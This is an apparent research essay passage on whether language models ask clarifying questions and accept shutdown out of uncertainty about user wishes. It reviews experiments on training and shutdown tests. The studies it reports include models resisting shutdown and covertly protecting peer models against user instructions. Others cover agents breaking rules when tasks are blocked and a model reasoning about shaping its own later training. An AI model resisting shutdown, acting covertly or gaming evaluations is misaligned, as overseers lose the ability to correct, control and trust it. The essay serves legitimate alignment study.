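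Demonstrations can also be based on measured uncertainty. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, had five language models answer each request, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. An entropy of 0.45 or more counted as a reason to ask. With five answers, any disagreement is enough, since even a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50 nats. Another model judged whether the request lacked essential information, and a further model decided when the two signals conflicted. Yang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 examples labelled this way. On CLAMBER, a benchmark of ambiguous requests, the trained model was right about whether to ask 65% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3-8B without this training.

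In use, the trained model decides in a single pass whether to ask a question, without input from the other five models. It learned to predict when those models would disagree, and it may do so from the wording of the request alone. So training on the other models' uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the trained model's questions depend on its own uncertainty.

Many developers also train on ratings of single replies, which can discourage questions. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, one 60% likely and the other 40%. A rater gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.4 for a clarifying question, because the question is sensible but doesn't answer the request. Guessing the likelier meaning earns 0.6 on average and asking earns 0.4, so the model learns to guess. If the rater instead scored the finished conversation and took off 0.1 for the extra turn, asking and then answering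 correctly would earn 0.9.

Su and Cardie suspected something like this when they found that models recognised ambiguous questions but didn't ask about them. If they are right, a model's failure to ask is poor evidence that it is certain, because training may have taught it to guess when in doubt.

### The developers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic also write down when their models should ask. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". The February 2025 version had a similar rule, which blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". That rule is a guideline, meaning a default that developers and users can override. OpenAI updated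 the document again on August 18, 2026, but none of the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern clarifying questions.

OpenAI expects agents that carry out long tasks to ask fewer questions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the model in such settings is "expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". A coding agent that proceeds without asking may therefore be doing what its developer wanted, however unsure it is.

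Anthropic published its constitution on January 21, 2026. It instructs Claude to seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", which ties asking to uncertainty much as the theory does. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer cultivating judgement to imposing rules, partly because they think training a narrow behaviour can change how Claude understands itself. They worry that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't benefit the person, it might come to care more about "covering myself" than about the person. A rule to confirm every deletion could similarly lead the model to ask in order to avoid blame, which would fit the approval explanation rather than the uncertainty one.

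Both companies clearly want a model to ask questions when it is unsure what the user wants. But the phrase "as appropriate" leaves the model to work out when a question is appropriate, and training might only have taught it to use a rough substitute for uncertainty, such as the length of the request.

### Putting a cost on each question

One way to find out whether a model has learned more than a fixed habit is to change how much a question costs. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with this reward:

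R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The prompt states α and β, so the model has the penalty for asking a question before it chooses whether to answer directly, give answers for several meanings at once, or ask one question first. One test question is how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or women's team. If asking raises expected accuracy from 50 to 65, it is worth doing when α is 2 but not when α is 20.

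One copy of the model played the user, who knew the intended meaning, and another played the assistant. For each question and pair of penalties, Berant and colleagues found the sequence of moves with the highest average reward across all the question's meanings, then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. They averaged across meanings so that a sequence would not be chosen just because it guessed one meaning correctly.

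The table shows how often each model asked as the stated cost rose. The two Gemini models had the instructions but no special training.

| Model | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B after training | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |

A model with a fixed habit of asking would not produce the results in the first row. The trained model also adjusted smoothly to penalties for asking that were not used in training. Gemma without this training and Gemini 2.5 Flash both asked more often as the penalty rose, when they should have asked less. Gemini 3 Flash did ask less often, though it adjusted less sharply than the trained model. Google has replaced all of these models, so the last two rows are weak evidence about current assistants.

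The model could have learned to ask less about everything when the prompt states a high cost, without weighing that cost against its doubt. Berant and colleagues therefore checked whether it dropped the right questions. They identified the cases where the best strategy changes between a cost of 0 and a cost of 20. The trained model made the right change in 45% of these cases, and 49% of the changes it made were right. Gemma without training scored 3% and 2% on the same questions. On the company-accounts dialogues that Su and Healey also used, the trained model scored 62% and 58%.

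The trained model also asked more often when the question was ambiguous (40% of the time) than when it was clear (26%). Untrained Gemma asked at nearly the same rate for both (67% and 65%). So training produced a policy that depends on the penalty for asking and, less reliably, on whether an answer would help. But training treated every meaning of a question as equally likely, which gave the model little reason to think about a particular user.

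### Rewarding what the answer reveals

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, put the model's belief about the user's goal into the reward itself. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to watch an agent handle simulated customer-service tasks and put questions to the customer on the agent's behalf. During training, the system knows the customer's true goal as a piece of text. The reward for a question is

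R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

where L is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the goal. P is the probability that the clarifier itself gives to that text. The reward is therefore positive if the exchange makes the true goal seem likelier to the model, and zero if the model doesn't ask. Early in training, the average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15, which corresponds to a 16% increase in the typical probability of each token.

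Deng and colleagues had the simulated customer give details only when a question was specific and relevant. If it had revealed its goal in reply to any question, the clarifier could have earned the reward by asking something generic.

The trained clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. The reward doesn't penalize asking. The number fell because a pointless exchange can distract the model and make the true goal seem less likely. Across five different agents, the share of tasks completed rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one. Better questions couldn't have raised the rate much further for some of these agents. The first completed 17.8% of tasks with the trained clarifier and 18% when it had a full statement of what the customer wanted.

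Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding the clarifier with another model's rating of each question. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to rating single replies. The clarifier trained this way did as well as the main version on the shop tasks used in training. On airline tasks, which it had not trained on, the agent completed 8%, compared with 14% when no clarifying questions were asked. With only 50 airline tasks, that is a difference of about three tasks, but it fits the suspicion that raters reward questions that sound good.

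This method comes closest to the theory, because a question is rewarded only if it improves the model's belief about what the person wants. However, the model calculates that improvement only during training. In use, it writes a question or doesn't without making that calculation, and it may have memorised the kinds of situation in which questions were rewarded. Its success on airline tasks is evidence against the crudest form of memorisation, since the training conversations were all about shops.

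### Recovering what the user left out

Both of those methods let the model choose whether to ask. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, focused on what to ask. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user that had the full description but offered no details unprompted, then wrote its own description of the image.

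The reward was the recovered utility, the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's description. If the researchers hid four details and the assistant recovered three, it earned 0.75. The general formula weights details by importance, but in training they all counted equally.

One version of the simulated user answered every question, while the other could lose patience and stop. The probability that the impatient version had stopped by question b, out of a maximum of B, was (b/B)^1.5. With a maximum of ten questions, it had a 9% chance of answering no more than two and a 35% chance of answering no more than five. Pranav M R and colleagues expected training with this version to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first.

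In tests with a patient user and one question per hidden detail, the assistant recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after training with a patient user. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so training had improved its questions, not its guesses. Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient users, where the assistant trained that way recovered 65.9% of the details and the one trained with a patient user recovered 69.1%.

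The improvement carried over to people. In a study, 76 participants each tried to reproduce a photograph by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, their final descriptions moved about twice as far towards the reference description, and they answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9. But the participants decided when to stop, and the assistant would have kept asking up to a limit of 15, so the lower number doesn't show that the assistant knew when it had learned enough.

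Training also didn't teach the assistant when to stop asking. Throughout training, it asked as many questions as there were hidden details, unless the user stopped first. When Pranav M R and colleagues later let it choose when to stop, it generally stopped too early and recovered fewer of the hidden details. This is good evidence that training can improve a model's grasp of what it doesn't know about a person's wishes, but weak evidence about whether doubt makes the model ask, because the experimenters had decided for it whether to ask.

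### Asking well and using the answer badly

In the off-switch game, the robot asks because the answer may change what it does. A model can learn to ask without learning to use the answer well. After Su and Healey's training, the two models were fairly good at judging when to ask, but when they correctly asked on an ambiguous turn, Llama's final answer was right only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%.

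Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty lies in answering after the clarification, but their figures don't isolate that step. If the model asked about the wrong thing, the simulated user replied only "irrelevant", so some of the failures come from bad questions. The models were also poor at the task in general and got only 38% and 36% of the clear questions right. Ambiguity accounts for the remaining gap of 10 points for Llama and 18 for Qwen.

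A model that can't calculate a percentage change may still have understood which year the user meant. To test whether it uses the user's answer, a researcher could check which column of the table its numbers come from. If the user says 2018 and the model takes its figures from 2019, it didn't use the answer. For an assistant with access to files, the researcher could check whether "keep the ones with client comments" changes which files it deletes. Even an assistant that passed this check might not defer, because none of the three reward methods trains a model to give way when the user overrules it.

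### Whether training disqualifies the evidence

A model's questions can be evidence of uncertainty even if developers trained it to ask, because training can produce behaviour that depends on uncertainty. A junior doctor learns in medical school to order a scan when the diagnosis is unclear, and the order still reflects the doctor's doubt. Berant and colleagues' model learned all its asking in training, but the policy it learned responds to the penalty for asking and partly to the ambiguity of the question.

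The sceptic is right about questions that both explanations predict equally well. Suppose an observer thinks doubt and vague wording are equally likely to be the cause of an assistant's questions. If each would lead the assistant to ask about the drafts 90% of the time, seeing it ask leaves the odds even. Now suppose the request is vague but the user has already made her wishes plain. Doubt would lead to a question 10% of the time, and vague wording 80% of the time. If the assistant goes ahead without asking, the odds in favour of doubt rise to 4.5 to 1.

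A fluent question does not prove that a model is uncertain. In the coloured-grid game, for example, the larger Qwen model asked fluent questions that were irrelevant.

### Separating vague wording from real doubt

In most training conversations, vague wording and real doubt about the user's wishes occur together, so a model could learn to respond to either. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of problem. They showed a model a user's past choices between AI tools, in which a value always came with a superficial trait. For example, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that is fair and uses informal language. They then swapped the traits, so that the tool that avoids harm used informal language and the fair one used formal language, and asked the model which the user would choose.

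Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the underlying value only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Showing them 40 past choices instead of 5 made no difference. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33%. The examples were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from training on them. It suggests that when a deep feature and a shallow one fit the examples equally well, models like these tend to pick the shallow one.

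A researcher could apply the same method to clarifying questions. The training conversations would involve fictional users, each with a record of past decisions. In half of the conversations, the request would be vague, the record would leave the user's wishes unclear, and the assistant would ask a question. In the other half, the request would be precise, the record would make the user's wishes clear, and the assistant would act without asking. The test would then combine vague requests with records that make the user's wishes clear, and precise requests with records that leave them unclear.

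- **Vague request, known wish:** The user types "clean up the folder". She has typed the same thing every Friday for a year, and almost every time she wanted the old drafts deleted and nothing else touched.
- **Precise request, unclear purpose:** The user types "delete the 40 files in Drafts dated before 1 January". There is no doubt about which files she means. But after four of her last ten orders like this one, she asked for the files back, because the history of the project turned out to matter more to her than a tidy folder.

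Suppose a deletion she wants is worth 1, a deletion she regrets is worth −3, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 but always gets a reliable answer. If the assistant is 98% sure about the Friday request, acting is worth 0.98 − 0.06, or 0.92, and asking is worth 0.88, so it should act. It should be only about 60% sure about the precise request, so acting is worth 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6, and asking is worth 0.5. An assistant that asks because it is uncertain should therefore ask about the precise request and carry out the Friday request, even though the Friday request is vaguer.

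| Explanation | Vague request, known wish | Precise request, unclear purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the user's wishes | Acts | Asks |
| Imitation based on wording | Asks | Acts |
| A rule to obey orders | Acts on its best reading | Acts |
| A rule to confirm every deletion | Asks | Asks |
| Approval or testing | Acts if questions annoy the user | Asks if someone would notice a mistake |

The researcher could measure how often the assistant behaves as the uncertainty explanation predicts. An assistant that asks only when it is unsure what the person wants would score 100%, and one that decides whether to ask from the wording alone would score 0%. But an assistant that always asks and one that never asks would both score 50%, so the researcher should report the two test conditions separately. Testing the approval explanation requires another comparison, in which the assistant learns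 that nobody will check the folder. If it then stops questioning the precise order, it was probably asking to avoid being caught.

Because the user's known wish is written in a record in the prompt, a model could learn to act whenever a record contains many preferences. All the records should therefore have the same length and number of preferences, but only some should bear on the request. The researcher should also ask the model in a separate conversation what each user would want. If it gives only a 60% chance that the Friday user wants the drafts deleted, asking her would be consistent with doubt about what she wants.

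Two more groups of models would make the results easier to interpret. One should train on all four combinations of wording and doubt, to show that models can learn the task. The other should train on the usual pairing with exceptions in perhaps one conversation in twenty, because real training data is unlikely to be perfectly consistent. The researcher should also run the test before this training, since an open model will already have habits from its developer's training.

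If the model decides whether to ask based on a request's wording, that shows only which cue it uses when its training is consistent with both wording and doubt. A commercial assistant might do better, because it has seen many more cases where the two don't match. If the model asks based on its doubt about what the person wants, the result is much stronger, because nothing in the training favoured doubt over wording.

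The two test conditions also work without the training stage, so anyone could try them on a commercial assistant. The precise request is probably the harder of the two. GPT-6-Astra and Claude-5-Sonnet already tend to notice when a request leaves something out, but an order to delete 40 named files is complete. The assistant's only reason to question it is what it knows about the person who gave it.

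## Shutdown tests on language models

Most of the experiments so far show whether a model asks questions, while shutdown tests show whether it stops when told to, which is closer to what the off-switch game describes. However, researchers designed these tests to find out whether models resist being switched off, and none of the tests below measured how sure a model was of what its user wanted.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

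*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the best-known test, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems.

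Thorstad gives rates for three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which their developers have since replaced. With no instruction about shutdown, they resisted it in 88% to 95% of trials. When told in the user's prompt to allow shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of trials and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4 resisted in 67% when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

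The shutdown notice didn't say that any person had decided on the shutdown, so the theory of uncertainty-based deference gives a model no more reason to accept it than to accept a random signal. The high rates of resistance without an instruction are therefore not evidence against the theory. An instruction to allow shutdown is good evidence of what the person giving it wants, so the theory can explain why resistance then fell so far. A plain rule of following instructions explains the drop just as well.

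Neither explains why Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their rules, than when it was in the user's message. OpenAI's chain of command gives the system prompt priority over the user's message. Some models resisted shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

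### The dispute over ambiguity

In 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran its own version of the test, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and read the model's written reasoning. The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without an instruction about shutdown and in 84% when the team told it in advance to allow shutdown. When the team told it that complying took priority over the maths problems, Gemini complied every time, even when the prompt also mentioned that a newer model would replace it. The same wording about priority eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

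The clearer prompt ranked the instructions and also told the model to comply by requesting the next problem. The team added the second part because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently believing that this was how to accept shutdown. Some of the earlier failures were therefore attempts to obey, and the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from ranking the instructions.

The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. One objection is that clearer wording did not work for every model (Grok 4's figure was 67%). The team also tried Schlatter and colleagues' clarified prompts in its own version of the test and found them less effective than its own wording. It took this as more evidence that models are very sensitive to phrasing. They are, but ambiguity explains little if every prompt that fails counts as ambiguous.

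Critics also disputed whether the models were confused at all. One argued that a model can see that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the task, and that an explicit enough instruction outweighs this reason. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a model pursuing the task in its prompt would be enough to produce the results, so they added no evidence of a general drive to survive. The two sides agree on most of the facts. A researcher could test the ambiguity explanation by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which instruction the user would put first. If the model confidently answers "shutdown" and then resists, ambiguity is a poor explanation.

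There is also some evidence against a stable wish to avoid shutdown. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game for points in which the highest-scoring choice came with a consequence such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight. In one version, a lower-scoring choice came with free time instead. They varied the severity of the consequence, or the amount of free time, from 0 to 10. In 26 of 48 combinations of model and consequence, the models showed no detectable trade-off between points and the consequence. This is weak evidence, because the stakes were imaginary and the models could reply only with a digit. Still, a model that strongly preferred to keep running should have responded to whether a shutdown was trivial or severe.

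### Why ambiguity can reduce deference

The theory predicts that an agent will defer more when it is less certain what people want, yet in these tests the models deferred less when their instructions were more ambiguous. The ambiguity, however, was about which instruction had priority. The same user gave both instructions, so doubt about priority may include some doubt about what the user wanted, but nobody measured this. Gemini's reasoning also shows doubt about whether the shutdown was real. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite being told in advance to allow shutdown, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle.

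Doubt about whether a shutdown notice is real can reduce deference even in an agent that fits the theory exactly. Suppose finishing the problems is worth 1 if the user wants them finished and −1 if she wants the agent off, and stopping is worth 0. The chance that she wants the problems finished is 10% if the notice is her real decision and 95% if it is part of the puzzle.

An agent that is sure the shutdown notice is real should stop. Suppose another agent thinks the notice is equally likely to be real or part of the puzzle. It puts the chance that the person wants the problems finished at 52.5%, so it should carry on. The second agent is far less certain of what the person wants, yet it defers less. It would ask what the person meant, but in this test it has nobody to ask.

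### Doubt about who is asking

A more recent test gives the model a way to resolve this kind of doubt. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) insert a shutdown request into a recorded session of an AI agent at work. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. The researchers collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two sets of programming tasks, and in 1.4% of cases on recorded conversations with real developers.

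They had also run the programming tasks with no way to check the request. In a third experiment, they hid a shutdown request in data that the agent read while working. The correct response is to ignore such a request. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to comply, could check | Failed to comply, couldn't check | Stopped for a hidden request |
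|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Most models complied much less when they couldn't check who was asking. But the runs without a signature check also named no trusted operator and tried each message at one point per task instead of ten. Still, the drop in compliance is in the same direction as in the calculation above.

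Fable 5's response seems to have depended most on the source of the request. It always obeyed when it could check the source, and it ignored all but one of the hidden requests. An agent should behave this way if its compliance depends on whether a stop order is really its operator's decision. But training against instructions hidden in data would produce the same pattern, whether or not the model was uncertain about the operator's wishes. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more like a model that responds to the words of a shutdown request wherever they appear.

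When the models could check, they complied most often with the only one of the six messages that didn't order the agent to stop. It said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. The theory would predict this result better than a rule of obeying stop orders would, because the message shows that nobody wants the work any more. But a model whose only goal was to complete tasks would also stop once it had no task left.

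Without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues found the least resistance to a halt requested by a "human overseer" (0.9% and 3.1% on the two sets of tasks) and the most to a warning that the token budget was nearly used up (20.6% and 31.1%). This is the closest their data comes to comparing a human decision with an automatic shutdown. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but so would a simple rule of obeying people. The budget warning could also make an agent hurry. Kimi, for example, wrote that it needed to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

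Doubt about the source can't explain every failure. In the developer conversations, 61% of failures to comply came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Agents commonly said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Another AI model sorted these stated reasons into categories, and the reasons may not be the real causes. In a further 18.5% of the explained failures in those conversations, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which was labelled DEFER, perhaps because it took "defer" to mean giving way to the human.

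GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of cases in every setting where they could check. Such high compliance doesn't support the theory by itself, because a model can stop reliably without being uncertain about what its user wants. *The Veto Variable* describes how this could happen if training rewarded deference directly, or if designers built an agent with no preference about how long it runs.

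### Vague rules and blocked tasks

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents would break a rule when doing so helped them complete a task. Some of the seven tasks involved machines that were about to shut down. Ten models broke the rule in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases.

Making the rule vague instead of clear raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points. This again looks like ambiguity reducing deference, but the ambiguity was in the rule, not in what the user valued. Blocking the permitted way to complete the task had a much larger effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Emphasising that the task was critical had no effect.

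In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck. Shortcuts fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4. A simple reminder of the rule reduced them just as much. The first result is encouraging for the theory, because an agent that wanted a human decision would use such a channel, but the reminder's equal effect weakens that evidence.

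### Models that protected other models

The DeepMind team's explanation fits a model that is trying to finish an assigned task. It fits less well with the results of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, in which Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if carried out faithfully. Nobody asked the models to protect the other model, and they learned only that it existed and how they had interacted with it in the past. All eight still sometimes acted to keep it running, against the user's instructions.

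Models protected uncooperative peers less often than peers they had worked well with. Gemini 3 Flash protected a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials of one kind, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. The presence of a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro resisted it 31% of the time on average with a peer present and 1% without. Most models acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused and sometimes tried to persuade the user to change course.

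Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the cause is unknown. Candidates include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overextended idea of harm and a real motive to preserve other models. None of these is doubt about the user's wishes, which the researchers didn't measure. A model might have thought that the user would regret losing a cooperative colleague, which would also explain why cooperative peers received more protection. But an agent with that worry should raise it with the user and accept the answer. If it acts secretly, the user can't supply the information it lacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly, which at least allowed the user to answer.

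Researchers could test this explanation by telling the model that the user has read the peer's full record and still wants the peer shut down. The model should then protect the peer much less if it had been doing so because it was unsure what the user wanted. There is little reason to expect a change if the protection came from loyalty to the peer or from role-play.

### A shutdown test for value uncertainty

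A proper test would vary how unsure the model is about what the user wants, how good the user's decisions are, and whether the shutdown is a human decision or an accident. Suppose an agent is reorganising a shared folder, and a record of the user's past choices makes it either 60% or 95% likely that she wants the job finished. Halfway through, the agent always receives the same message, "Stop now," and a log shows whether the user sent it or a faulty timer sent it at random.

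The record also shows how reliable she is. If she is right 90% of the time, she stops 90% of the jobs she would regret and 10% of those she would be glad of. Finishing is worth 1 if she wants the job finished and −1 if she doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. The theory then makes these predictions.

| Chance she wants the job finished, before the message | Who sent it | Chance afterwards | Prediction |
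|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | The user, right 90% of the time | 14% | Stop |
| 95% | The user, right 90% of the time | 68% | Carry on |
| 95% | The user, right 99% of the time | 16% | Stop |
| 60% | The user, right 55% of the time | 55% | Carry on |
| 60% | The timer | 60% | Carry on |
| 95% | The timer | 95% | Carry on |

A model with a rule to obey the user would stop in the first four rows. A model with a rule to obey every shutdown signal would stop in all six, as would one that had learned to respond to the words "Stop now". Researchers who compared only the first and last rows would find what the theory predicts, but a rule to obey the user would produce the same result.

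Before the message arrives, the researchers would need to use a separate conversation to measure what the model believes, because the model may not draw the intended conclusion from the record. They would also need to remove the doubt about priority that complicates the maths test. They could tell the model that the job and the stop button both exist to serve the user's wishes, and that the user would want it to carry on after a mistaken stop. Without that permission, a well-trained model might stop in every row, which would be good for safety but would show that the model can defer even when it has no doubt about what its user wants.

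Researchers should run the test both with and without permission, because the version with permission shows how the model uses discretion that most users never explicitly give it. They should also let the model ask the user to confirm. A model that asks in the second row and then obeys the user's answer is deferring, even though it didn't stop at once. As in ShutdownMod, researchers can record the model's next action without carrying it out.

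A model could produce the predicted pattern just because it had learned to respond to percentages and logs, so the strongest version of the test would also steer the model's internal uncertainty about what the user wants.

### From tests to use

A model that passes this test might still behave differently in use. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo Research, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will influence later training, without being prompted to and in situations that don't mention training. For example, it sometimes reasons that if it misbehaves now, training could reinforce the misbehaviour.

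In a shutdown test, a model that reasons like this might stop so that later models will be trained to stop, even though it is quite sure the user wants the job finished. The researchers would then mistake concern about training for doubt about the user. If the model believed that nobody would train on a real user's session, it would lose that reason to stop. Nobody knows how often such reasoning affects responses to shutdown. In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

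Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has found similar reasoning in its own models, and it was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a safety test. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the test rewards. This could push shutdown results in either direction, since one model might stop to please the examiners while another might resist because it thinks they want it to overcome the shutdown.

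More realistic tests may reduce the problem. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The developer conversations averaged 0.79 with the shutdown exchange included, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use, while both sets of programming tasks averaged about 0.95 or more. Models failed to comply in 1.4% of the developer conversations, a rate between those for the two sets of programming tasks. There is therefore no clear sign that these models resist more when a test looks real, although the tasks and scoring also differed, and the models under test may have rated the transcripts differently from the judges.

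Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for this reasoning throughout training, where they find it most concerning, not just in the finished model. Repeating the six-row test on versions of a model saved during training could help. If later versions stopped more often for the user who is right only 55% of the time, but their estimates of her wishes and reliability stayed the same, training would have taught the model to stop for some reason other than doubt about what she wants.

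## Records of AI agents in everyday use

Records of ordinary use largely avoid the problem of models recognising a test, because the users are real people with work to do. But nobody controls what those users ask for or measures how sure the agent is of what they want.

The largest study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers Claude Code, a coding agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its analysis of questions used 500,000 interactive sessions. A turn ended when Claude finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the conversations, so Claude classified details such as how complex each goal was and why each stop happened.

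As goals became more complex, Claude asked for clarification more often and users interrupted more often, but Claude's questions increased faster. On the most complex goals, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the values given for Anthropic's chart in *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software company Cosmic AI. Cosmic AI describes Claude as asking more than twice as often as people interrupt, while Anthropic reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If the 16.4% figure and Anthropic's comparison are both right, Claude asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

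Anthropic thinks this suggests that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". It adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### Why harder tasks bring more questions

The theory that AI agents defer because they are uncertain what users want predicts that an agent will ask more questions on complex tasks if it is less sure what the user wants from them. But a task's complexity does not measure the agent's uncertainty, and the number of questions could double while that uncertainty stayed the same.

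Suppose Claude has a fixed 1% chance of asking a question at each decision. The chance that it asks at least one question is 7.7% in a turn with 8 decisions and 16.5% in a turn with 18. That increase is about the size of the one Anthropic found, even though this hypothetical agent is no more uncertain on hard tasks than on easy ones. Longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt, which might be why interruptions rose too.

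Part of the pattern could also come from how Claude rated the sessions. If it saw its own questions while rating, it may have rated some goals as complex because it had asked about them.

Training is another possible cause, since Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. Claude Code also has a Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything. Anthropic notes that this mode may affect how often Claude asks, and people probably use it more for large jobs.

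Users also choose which tasks to delegate. Newer users let Claude run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suspects that experienced users assign a disproportionate share of the complex tasks. If so, comparing simple and complex tasks partly means comparing different people.

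A better analysis would count questions per decision and compare complex requests that state what the user wants with equally complex ones that don't. If Claude asked questions equally often in both cases, uncertainty about what the user wants would be a poor explanation for them.

### What the questions are about

Anthropic also published the most common reasons why Claude stopped. The last column of the table is an interpretation of those reasons.

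| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What Claude may have lacked |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Technical judgement, or knowledge of the user's wishes |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The meaning of the request, or knowledge of the user's wishes |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | Access |
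| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission, or knowledge of the user's wishes |

A third of the stops were for facts or access, which have little to do with what the user values. Another 59% were for choices, vague requests and approvals, any of which could involve the user's wishes. Choices between approaches, for example, would include Claude asking whether to store data in one file or several when the user only cares that the program works. They would also include Claude asking whether the user wants a quick prototype or code that her colleagues can maintain for years, which depends on what she values.

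Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and sorts decisions into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Researchers could sort Claude's questions the same way. Planning questions are more likely to concern what the user wants, so the theory that AI systems defer because of this uncertainty would gain support if planning questions, rather than execution questions, increased when users' goals were unclear.

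The same study found that Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for expert users and 5 for novices. Experts also frame their requests more precisely, which leaves less to ask about, so this difference doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that an agent defers more to a more competent person. The records don't separate the effect of the user's competence from the effect of more precise requests.

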